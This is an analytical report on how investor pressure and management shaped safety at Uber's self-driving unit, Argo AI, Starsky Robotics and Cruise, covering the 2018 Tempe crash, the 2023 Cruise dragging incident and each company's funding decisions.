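
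Khosrowshahi seems to have changed his mind about the self-driving program after ATG had already made its most important decisions. ABC15 reports that he and other executives left a briefing in Pittsburgh, only days before the crash, convinced that Uber should continue the program.

### One driver, gentler braking and a warning

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other noted the system's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October, ATG gave both jobs to one person, who logged mistakes on a tablet. ATG told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified the logging and that the change let it run more test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees objected on safety grounds. Cruise used two people (Fortune, 2019).

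Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and saw internal emails, reported that managers were anxious to give Khosrowshahi an impressive demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were switching off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve by itself in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because sudden moves could startle other drivers and the safety driver should already have taken over. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

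On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed a warning to ATG's head and to other executives and lawyers, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). Miller also complained of poorly trained drivers and of accidents that nobody had promptly investigated, Smart Cities Dive reports, and proposed putting a second person back in each car.

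Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with ATG's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. But those records cover only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller may have counted damage from manual driving or minor scrapes. The email shows that someone inside ATG had seen the danger of using one driver, but not that the leadership would have ignored the warning, since they had only five days to act on it.

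### The crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo test car from ATG approached at about 44 mph under automatic control. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
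|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
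| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG knew people did this. It trained its safety drivers to watch for them, and its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

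1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than ATG allowed. ATG capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, although police tests found that the car could manage about 9 on that road. ATG also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap.

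In an emergency like this, the system first held off braking for one second, in case it was a false alarm and to let the safety driver take over. It didn't alert the driver during that second. If braking as hard as ATG allowed could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake that hard. If it could no longer prevent one, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

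The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver took the wheel at 0.02 seconds, and the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. ATG and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

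### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The investigators also blamed ATG's "inadequate safety culture". ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, even though earlier checks had caught 18 drivers in less than a year breaking the ban on phones. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross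 there, which drugs may have influenced.

### Nine months off the road

ATG stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. Stopping before the governor acted is evidence of caution, though weaker evidence than stopping before anyone had died would have been. ATG closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. It had changed a great deal by the time it returned to public roads on 20 December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

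| | At the time of the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| ATG's emergency braking | Held off for one second, and only if it could prevent a crash | Immediate, even if it could only soften a crash |
| People crossing away from crosswalks | Not expected | Expected |
| Objects that change classification | Past positions discarded | Past positions kept |
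| Checks on safety drivers | Occasional review of footage | Live monitoring, with alerts to driver and supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department with experienced leaders |

ATG solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took precedence. It did this within nine months, so the factory braking had probably been off because nobody made it a priority rather than because the problem was especially hard.

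In ATG's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB concluded only that the changes in oversight and safety management were beginning to address the failings. It asked ATG to finish its full safety management system, which ATG expected to take until 2024.

Some employees doubted that the culture had changed. Most of the leaders had stayed, and Business Insider found that senior managers were told at a meeting in September 2018, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019."

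### New investors, a listing and a sale

In April 2019, a week after Uber filed to go public, Toyota (2019) announced a $1 billion joint investment in ATG with Denso and SoftBank. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, including the new money, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). Somerville (2019), in *Toyota, Denso, SoftBank invest $1B in Uber's AV unit*, called the investment much-needed funding on the eve of Uber's share offering. Uber's tone had also become more cautious. Axios reports that Uber predicted in its listing documents a long period in which human drivers and self-driving cars would work side by side.

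In February 2020, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the company's results that "the era of growth at all costs is over" and that investors increasingly demanded profitable growth. Uber later reported that its self-driving unit, ATG, and its other technology programmes lost $72 million in the last quarter of 2020, down from $130 million a year earlier. These totals don't show whether safety work also shrank.

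Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora on 7 December 2020. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Uber would own 26% of Aurora, and Uber, ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved would together own about 40%. The two companies would also work together to launch self-driving cars on Uber's ride-hailing network. The sale closed on 19 January 2021, according to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2021).

Chapman and Hull reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. A 40% share would be worth $4 billion, or $3.6 billion after subtracting the $400 million Uber invested in Aurora. ATG's implied value had therefore roughly halved in 20 months, even though its safety had improved since the crash, perhaps because the whole industry now expected self-driving to take longer.

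Aurora thus bought a more careful organisation than ATG had been at the time of the crash. In its announcement, reproduced in Collision Repair's *Through a strategic partnership with Uber, Aurora paves a path*, Aurora praised ATG's staff for having "built a strong safety culture". A buyer has reason to praise what it is buying, but the NTSB had publicly described many of the reforms a year earlier, so Aurora had better evidence than most buyers of a start-up. If Uber had sold ATG in the summer of 2018, when some of its executives were already pushing for a sale, many of the reforms would have been unfinished. Whether the new habits survived the sale depends on what Aurora did later.

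### Investor pressure or poor management?

The argument for blaming investors is that Uber's planned listing made ATG's losses harder to justify, that these losses put ATG at risk of closure, and that managers who feared closure wanted more miles and a smooth ride for their new boss. Employees' accounts and internal documents support these claims. Some employees also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, which added to the pressure. Uber said that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them.

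The link between wanting a smooth ride and switching off hard braking is an inference. The engineers' email gave a different reason, and ATG told the NTSB that it had suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms. An engineer who had worked closely with ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, thought the real problem was poor communication, and that teams did not know which features others had disabled.

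ATG was also careless before anyone threatened to close it. In December 2016, under Kalanick, its cars ran red lights in San Francisco, where Uber was testing without the permit that California required. Uber blamed a safety driver, but Morris notes that the automated system was at fault. ATG wasn't short of money either. Uber's spending on self-driving and related projects rose by 67% in 2017 and 19% in 2018. Hiring a safety manager and watching footage that ATG already had would have cost very little in comparison.

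The timing of the reforms also points to management. ATG made most of them four months before the new investors arrived, under the same owner and the same head, while it was still losing money and Uber was still preparing to go public. ATG became more careful without a more patient owner, though it took a death and a federal investigation.

Pressure probably had its greatest effect on the decision to cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Business Insider's sources said that the change let ATG log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers, when managers treated miles as a measure of progress. A colleague with a laptop in the passenger seat might not have seen Herzberg in time, but would probably have noticed that the driver was watching television. Better managers might have kept the second person despite the pressure, as Cruise did, but with less pressure even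 ATG's managers would have had less reason to make the cut.

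## Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, closed for lack of investors

Uber sold its self-driving unit after a fatal crash and a federal investigation. Argo AI, which developed robotaxis, and Starsky Robotics, which developed driverless trucks, closed when their funding stopped, and neither closure followed a serious crash. Both companies presented themselves as unusually careful, so their closures give some idea of how funders treat caution when no accident has forced a decision, though two companies are too few to be conclusive.

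### Why Ford stopped paying for Argo

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in late 2016. Salesky had helped start Google's self-driving car project, and Rander had worked on Uber's. Ford committed $1 billion the next year. Volkswagen finalised a deal in 2020, adding $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit valued at $1.6 billion, according to Naughton and Raymunt. The two commitments totalled about $3.6 billion. The carmakers did not intend to fund Argo alone. Bloomberg (2021) reported that Argo was working with bankers on a private funding round and had considered going public that year.

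In May 2022, Argo began running driverless test cars in Miami and Austin during daytime business hours. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) reports that in July Argo laid off 150 people and closed its operation in Washington, DC, calling these "prudent adjustments". On 26 October, Ford announced that it would wind Argo down and wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained the decision to analysts that day in the *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). By one estimate, the industry had spent more than $100 billion on fully driverless cars, and nobody had found a way to run them profitably on a large scale. Besides better software, a robotaxi service would need depots, detailed maps, a huge fleet, and human drivers for when bad weather kept the robotaxis off the road.

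Ford also said Argo could not attract new investors, according to DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems*. But Farley told the analysts that access to funding was "one of maybe ten factors". Ford had $32 billion in cash, and its finance chief said it was "not capital constrained". So Argo closed for lack of investors only in the sense that its existing owners would not continue without new ones. Volkswagen left because Ford did, according to people who spoke to Naughton and Raymunt.

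Ford expected the money to pay off sooner if it spent it on driver assistance. It already sold BlueCruise, a system that requires drivers to watch the road, and wanted a version that would let them look away on highways. Doug Field, who led Ford's advanced technology work, said that skilled people were a tighter constraint than capital, and Ford planned to move several hundred of Argo's staff to the new system.

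Ford's new system replaced one safety problem with another. Field pointed out that a fully driverless car doesn't have to hand control back and forth between the computer and the customer, as this system would. The Tempe crash had shown the danger of relying on an inattentive person to take over.

### The funding squeeze of 2022

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 3% by September. Higher rates hurt companies most when their profits are years away. If the yearly return an investor demands rises from 10% to 13%, a payment due in eight years is worth 19% less today.

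Higher rates can explain only part of the 80% fall in Aurora's shares that year. Investors probably also decided that self-driving would make less money, or make it later, than they had thought. The chipmaker Intel listed its self-driving business, Mobileye, at less than half the $50 billion it had reportedly hoped for.

Lienert and White (2022) contrasted Ford's decision with that of GM, which was increasing its investment in Cruise at the time, though both companies were losing heavily on self-driving. They saw the contrast as a sign of how hard it was for carmakers to pay for both self-driving and electric vehicles.

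### How careful was Argo?

Argo still put two trained people in every test car in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021). This is the best evidence of Argo's caution. Uber had cut its crews to one person before the Tempe crash, and Argo must have been just as tempted to get many more miles from each driver.

Argo also asked TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit how it chose, trained and oversaw those people, the areas in which the NTSB had found Uber's unit weakest. EV Pulse reports that candidates had to pass a criminal background check, a driving record check and a drug test, and that no US law required an outside assessment. In December 2021, the auditors found that Argo met industry best practice and sometimes exceeded it.

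TÜV SÜD also reviewed the cars before the driverless tests began. It examined Argo's analysis of possible hazards and plans for dealing with them, then watched final tests on a track, according to a press release from Argo AI (2022). An outside review is stronger evidence than the company's own assurance. But Argo requested both reviews, and the release gives no test results, such as how often the cars had failed.

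The safety advisory council is weaker evidence. In August 2022, Argo AI (2022) announced a panel of five outsiders, including Robert Sumwalt, who had chaired the NTSB during its Uber investigation. The panel would give advice and feedback, and the announcement mentioned no power to stop a launch. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania Experts, Lawmakers Ponder AV Safety Regulations*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, welcomed the independent advice but asked what the council's role would be. Argo acknowledged that none of the members had expertise specifically in self-driving vehicles. The company closed 12 weeks later, so the council had little time to change anything.

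Argo set up its panel of five safety advisers just after the July layoffs, when an impatient company might have dropped safety work first. But a panel that small costs little, and it could also have reassured investors. Nobody has published how many of the 150 people laid off worked on safety.

Accounts of Argo's crash record conflict. Government Technology's *Truck T-Bones Self-Driving Car* describes a January 2018 crash in Pittsburgh in which a truck ran a red light and hit an Argo car, sending two of the car's four occupants to hospital. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette wrote in 2022 that no Argo car had been in an accident since then. But TechPlugged's *Argo AI has assembled a team of independent experts* counts ten collisions reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The newspaper may have meant only serious accidents.

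Even a reliable crash count would be hard to interpret. FreightWaves' *Waymo tops NHTSA's list for autonomous vehicle crashes* says that companies reported 130 crashes to the regulator between June 2021 and May 2022, and that the figures were not adjusted for fleet size. Waymo reported the most, but the IIHS later found that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

There is some evidence that Argo was cautious, but it is limited. Most of it shows good procedures that Argo itself publicised. It would be stronger evidence if Argo had delayed a launch or halted its tests when doing so hurt the company, but there is no known case of this.

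### Starsky's founder blames investors

Starsky, founded in 2015, was a far smaller company and raised about $21 million, including $16.5 million in March 2018. Its trucks would drive themselves on highways, while people in an office steered them remotely on the local roads at either end. In June 2019, one of them drove 9.4 miles along Florida's Turnpike with nobody inside, which the company called a first for a heavy truck on a public highway.

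Starsky Robotics had put considerable effort into safety by then. Its first step after the 2018 funding round was to hire a director of safety policy, according to the director's own account, written for the company. Gizmodo reports that Starsky was the first driverless-truck company to send the US Department of Transportation a voluntary safety self-assessment.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, announced its closure in a March 2020 essay, which FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* quotes at length. He wrote that the work of recording and fixing failures was "invisible" to investors, who were more impressed when rivals' trucks could sometimes change lanes by themselves. Making such a feature reliable might take 10 to 1,000 times as much work as making it succeed occasionally, but a demonstration wouldn't show the difference.

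Seltz-Axmacher asked how investors who expect founders to lie to them could have believed that the Florida run had only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. He told Jim Park, an editor at a trucking magazine, that Starsky decided when to remove the driver partly by counting consecutive trips in which the safety driver never had to intervene. If 100 similar trips in a row go perfectly, an observer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such trips would need a driver. To show with the same confidence that the chance of a fatal accident was below one in a million, Starsky would have needed about 3 million trips without a fatal accident. With fewer trips, the estimate had to rest on engineering analysis, which most investors could not check.

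Seltz-Axmacher had reasons to tell the story this way. Being too careful for investors is more flattering to a founder than building a poor business, and he was still trying to sell the company's patents. But much of what he said was unflattering. He admitted that he took far too long to understand what investors wanted. He also told Park that the Florida run was a single test, and that Starsky would probably have needed another couple of years to drive the same stretch all day, every day.

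Starsky's co-founder blamed the shutdown on "timing, more than anything else", according to Crowe (2020), in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*. His essay also cited disappointing stock-market listings by other technology companies, a recession in trucking, and AI that had not lived up to its promise. He did not put most of the blame on attitudes to safety.

Other people's accounts don't cite safety as a reason for Starsky's failure. In FreightWaves' *Mass layoffs reported after Starsky Robotics fails to find buyer, investors*, Paul Schlegel, a former senior vice president, said that a key investor pulled out of a funding round at the last minute in November 2019. Starsky had only enough money to last until the end of January. It was also losing money on a conventional trucking fleet of about 50 drivers, which it had set up to help pay for the driverless work. Schlegel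 thought that some investors disliked companies that own physical assets.

In Transport Topics' *Starsky Robotics Exits Autonomous Truck Space*, Richard Bishop, a consultant on automated vehicles, gave another explanation. He said that the field was crowded and that rivals' progress toward full automation had overtaken Starsky's plan for remote driving. Those rivals had also raised more money, about $298 million for TuSimple and $200 million for Plus.ai, but their success doesn't show that they were less careful.

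The failed funding round is the best reason to doubt that Starsky closed because of its caution. The $20 million round was nearly complete about 11 months after Starsky published its safety self-assessment. Investors put off by that work would probably have left sooner. The reporting quotes none of the investors who turned Starsky down, so their reasons are unknown.

### Was distant revenue the real cause?

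A simpler explanation for both closures is that revenue was too far away, and that investors would have left however careful the companies were. Ford's reasons fit this well, since depots and fleets would have cost a careless robotaxi company just as much. Starsky's closure fits too. Its $16.5 million round had lasted about 22 months, so at a similar rate of spending another $20 million would have lasted a little over two years, about as long as Seltz-Axmacher thought it would take to master one short stretch of highway.

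Revenue was distant for every self-driving company, but some kept their funding, so something else must have decided which ones lost it. Argo seems to have lost its funding because Ford had a more attractive project for the same engineers. Starsky probably lost its funding through some mixture of low expected profit margins, an unprofitable trucking business and bad luck with one investor.

Safety is also hard to separate from the wait for revenue, because a company can't sell driverless rides until the car is safe enough to go without a driver. Much of the time and money goes into reaching that point. Farley said one of the breakthroughs still missing was software that could drive more safely than a human in complex cities. An investor who won't wait for revenue is therefore also unwilling to wait for the safety work that has to come first.

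Seltz-Axmacher wanted Starsky to run the trucks itself instead of selling the technology to other firms, partly because it could then keep them parked for 10 to 15 hours a day to avoid heavy traffic, rain and hail. Investors disliked this model. He complained that they would prefer a $1 billion business with a 90% margin to a $5 billion business with a 50% margin, although, if he meant yearly sales, the larger business would earn almost three times as much. Investors may have been thinking only of the low margins, but they were also turning down a way to keep unreliable trucks out of dangerous conditions.

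The most defensible version of Seltz-Axmacher's claim is that investors gave Starsky no credit for its safety work. That alone would put a careful start-up at a disadvantage to rivals that spent the same money on impressive features. Argo's experience suggests making safety work visible may not be enough to attract investors. The company hired respected outside auditors and published their favourable conclusions, but still found no new investors.

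## Cruise and General Motors, 2016 to 2024

When Ford gave up on Argo in October 2022, General Motors (GM) was still increasing its spending on Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary in San Francisco. Two years later, GM stopped funding robotaxis too. In the intervening period, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street, and the company failed to tell most of its regulators about the dragging. Cruise is a useful test of whether accidents cause developers to lose funding. One of Cruise's investors had also made a large payment conditional on a launch.

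### A payment for being ready to launch

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion. GM (2018) announced that the fund would pay $900 million when the deal closed and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". GM added $1.1 billion and expected the combined sum to pay for a large-scale launch starting in 2019. SoftBank did commit to some patience, since neither it nor GM could look for a way to cash out elsewhere for seven years, Fortune (2018) reported.

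Under a condition like SoftBank's, extra testing costs more because it also delays the payment, and a company short of cash might not survive the wait. The terms GM announced mentioned regulatory approval but no outside assessment of whether the cars were safe.

Cruise did not urgently need the money, however. According to GM's annual report for 2021, Cruise ended that year with $3.1 billion in cash and securities, and its operations used $1.2 billion during the year. At that rate it could have kept going for about two and a half years without SoftBank's second tranche, which would have added 13 months. SoftBank would also receive more shares in return for the tranche.

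Cruise met the condition in January 2022, when it still lacked the permit it needed to charge passengers in California. Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Begins Offering Driverless Rides* reported that opening free rides to the public had triggered the payment. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and interim chief executive, described the milestone as the start of "fully driverless" operation, according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. Either way, the service collected no fares, and the payment it triggered was more than two and a half times the revenue Cruise would report in all its years under GM.

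There is no known evidence that Cruise opened its cars to the public sooner than its engineers advised, though the $1.35 billion tranche seems a strong reason to launch early. Cruise missed its 2019 target by more than two years, even with that money still to come. Unready technology probably explains much of the delay, but the tranche did not force Cruise to launch on schedule.

The condition also can't have driven the later expansion, because GM announced in March 2022 that it was buying SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and would invest the $1.35 billion itself (GM, 2022). SoftBank more than doubled its $900 million in under four years, a return of about 25% a year, and left more than three years before the seven-year term ended. Its exit came 18 months before the collision, so GM bore the cost of the collision instead.

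Cruise's staff also stood to gain financially from milestones and an exit. After buying Cruise in 2016, GM gave some of them shares that depended on technical and commercial milestones. Later awards, covering 66 million shares by the end of 2021, would pay out only if Cruise went public or changed ownership.

Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*, reports that Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, was thought to favour a stock-market listing and had resisted GM chief executive Mary Barra's wish for Cruise to help with driver assistance in GM's own cars. Ammann was forced out in December 2021. GM's buyout of SoftBank's stake ended the debate about a listing, and Cruise gave its staff another way to sell shares. GM now owned about 80% of Cruise, whose future depended almost entirely on GM's patience.

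### The expansion of 2022 and 2023

Barra told shareholders in early 2022 that Cruise was getting closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2022). GM also set a target of $1 billion for 2025. In June 2022, California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, a first for the state (Liedtke, 2022, *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). By September, Cruise had permits for Phoenix, was pursuing a service in Austin, and was looking at Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

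Cruise had about 950 self-driving cars by autumn 2023. To bring in $1 billion a year, each would have had to earn nearly $2,900 a day, so the 2025 target required a far larger fleet. According to Hetzner, analysts also thought robotaxis could compete with human drivers on cost only at a large scale. Cruise therefore needed permission to expand, and anything that turned regulators or the public against the company threatened its plan.

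GM told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric". Outsiders could not easily tell how well Cruise kept to this. KQED notes that Cruise's cars often caused traffic jams in San Francisco. Cruise described the October 2023 collision as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million.

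### The collision of 2 October 2023

The fullest account of the crash and its aftermath is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Luu published detailed notes on it. At 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk in central San Francisco against a red signal. She crossed the lane of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. What followed took only seconds:

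1. The Cruise car steered slightly to the right and braked hard, but hit her and stopped.
2. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. After an impact of that kind, the design called for the car to pull over so that it wouldn't block traffic.
3. The car moved off with the woman underneath it. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.
4. One wheel was spinning against her leg. The system interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a faulty sensor and stopped the car, which might otherwise have driven as far as 100 feet.

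The Nissan's driver fled, and firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the seriously injured woman. A human driver was to blame for the first impact, but the dragging resulted from Cruise's design. By 2 November, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. As with the braking systems on Uber's test cars, the problem seems to have been fairly easy to fix once someone made it a priority.

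### What Cruise showed its regulators

An engineering director told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew before Cruise's first meeting with officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event, let it "speak for itself", and explain the dragging only if someone asked.

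| Officials | What they saw on 3 October | Did anyone discuss the dragging that day? | When they got a clear view of the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, over a poor connection | No | Unclear |
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Full video, which kept freezing or going blank | No | Cruise sent a copy that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Disputed: Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, but officials recalled not seeing the end | No | 13 October |
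| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | None; Cruise's employee recalled offering the video, and the official recalled no offer | No | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times, without faults | Yes, because the officials asked | 3 October |

Some Cruise employees noticed that officials had missed the most important point, that the car had moved again. One wrote after the DMV meeting that "no regulator has really clued in", and another wrote that Cruise was lucky the officials hadn't asked. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and included it in the third, after GM urged the company to do so.

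Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video within hours, which partly supports this, since a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have done so. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

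Cruise was less open with the public. After senior members of its press team knew that the car had not stopped immediately after the impact, the team kept telling reporters for hours that it had. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel wrote almost nothing about GM's part in these events, although it also represented GM.

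Commercial pressure probably contributed. Quinn Emanuel described executives who felt "under siege" from headlines blaming Cruise for the first impact, when Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco. They concentrated on correcting the headlines and neglected everything else. Even on 23 October, Cruise was asking a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion. The consultant replied that the DMV was angry and might revoke Cruise's permit.

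A shortage of money cannot explain why Cruise did not tell officials about the dragging, though, because doing so would have cost almost nothing. Luu considers such behaviour normal in technology companies and thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. If so, the main cause may have been habits common across the industry, which a more patient owner might not have changed.

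The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise kept carrying passengers in driverless cars for another three weeks, whereas Uber had stopped its tests the day after the Tempe crash.

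### Lost permits and lost staff

On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars in California. Cruise's chief legal officer understood the DMV to be complaining that the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it, and that Cruise should have pointed out the car's second movement straight away. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Better disclosure might have softened the DMV's response, but it would not have fixed the car's failure to detect the person.

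Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. It paused driverless service everywhere that week and recalled all 950 cars in November. NHTSA had begun investigating on 16 October whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and it closed the case with the recall. The CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalized for withholding information. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations.

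These fines were small compared with Cruise's losses, which averaged about $3.3 million a day in 2021. At that rate, even $1.5 million equaled only about 11 hours of losses. Losing the permit was a much heavier penalty because it shut Cruise out of its most important market and delayed its growth everywhere else.

The chief executive and other senior leaders resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Eleven employees who had some involvement in briefing regulators left, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff. The layoffs also made it harder to gather accounts of the accident. Quinn Emanuel didn't learn until afterwards that two remote operators had described seeing the collision or the car pulling over. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

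GM reduced Cruise's spending after the crash but did not close the company. Mathews (2024) reports in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that Cruise had resumed testing its cars in Houston and other cities, and was officially committed to relaunching until the day GM withdrew.

### Why GM stopped, and how much it had spent

On 10 December 2024, GM said it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and cost of expansion and an "increasingly competitive" market. Barra told analysts that combining Cruise's engineers with GM's would be "more efficient". GM's shares rose about 3% after the market closed that day. The following February, GM completed its purchase of Cruise and moved Cruise's work to driver assistance in personal cars (GM, 2025).

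The conflicting totals for GM's spending, $2.4 billion and more than $10 billion, seem to measure different things. GM's own announcements and accounts, together with the reported purchase price, give the following payments up to 2022:

| Year | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.58 billion | Cruise's previous owners |
| 2018 | $1.10 billion | Cruise |
| 2019 | $0.69 billion | Cruise |
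| 2021 | $1.00 billion | Cruise |
| 2022 | $2.10 billion | SoftBank |
| 2022 | $1.35 billion | Cruise, in place of SoftBank's second tranche |

These add up to $6.8 billion, so $2.4 billion is too low as a total. It matches the sum of the first three payments and may leave out everything after 2019.

The larger figure is plausible. Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses under GM, but outside investors covered at least $3.1 billion of that: $900 million from SoftBank in 2018, about $500 million from other investors in 2019, and $1.7 billion from Microsoft, Walmart and others in 2021. If GM covered the remaining $7 billion or so, and also paid $2.7 billion to SoftBank and Cruise's previous owners, it spent nearly $10 billion before buying out the other shareholders. This is a rough estimate, because accounting losses don't exactly match cash spending, and it doesn't show how much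 was spent on safety.

### Did the crash end the funding?

GM did not mention the crash in its reasons for withdrawing. The strongest evidence against blaming the crash is that GM kept funding Cruise for another 14 months. GM later estimated that ending robotaxi work would save about $1 billion a year (Fortune, 2025), and at that rate those 14 months cost it about $1.2 billion. If the collision and the lost trust had been enough to end GM's support, it could have closed Cruise in late 2023, when Cruise had lost its permit, its leaders were leaving and closure would have been easy to explain.

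Uber's experience also suggests that a serious crash doesn't necessarily drive investors away. Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in its self-driving unit 13 months after one of the unit's cars killed Elaine Herzberg. But they invested in 2019, when the industry was young and the funding squeeze of 2022 had not yet begun, and Uber's cars had already returned to public roads. Cruise still had to win back its regulators' trust, and investors had become much less forgiving.

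The cost of expansion would have been a serious problem for Cruise even without the crash. Its revenue under GM was less than $500 million, including $309 million from 2019 to 2021, before it had charged anyone for a driverless ride. Ford had closed Argo for similar reasons without a comparable accident. GM also had another use for Cruise's engineers. Barra had reportedly favoured it since at least 2021, and GM eventually adopted it despite Ammann's earlier resistance.

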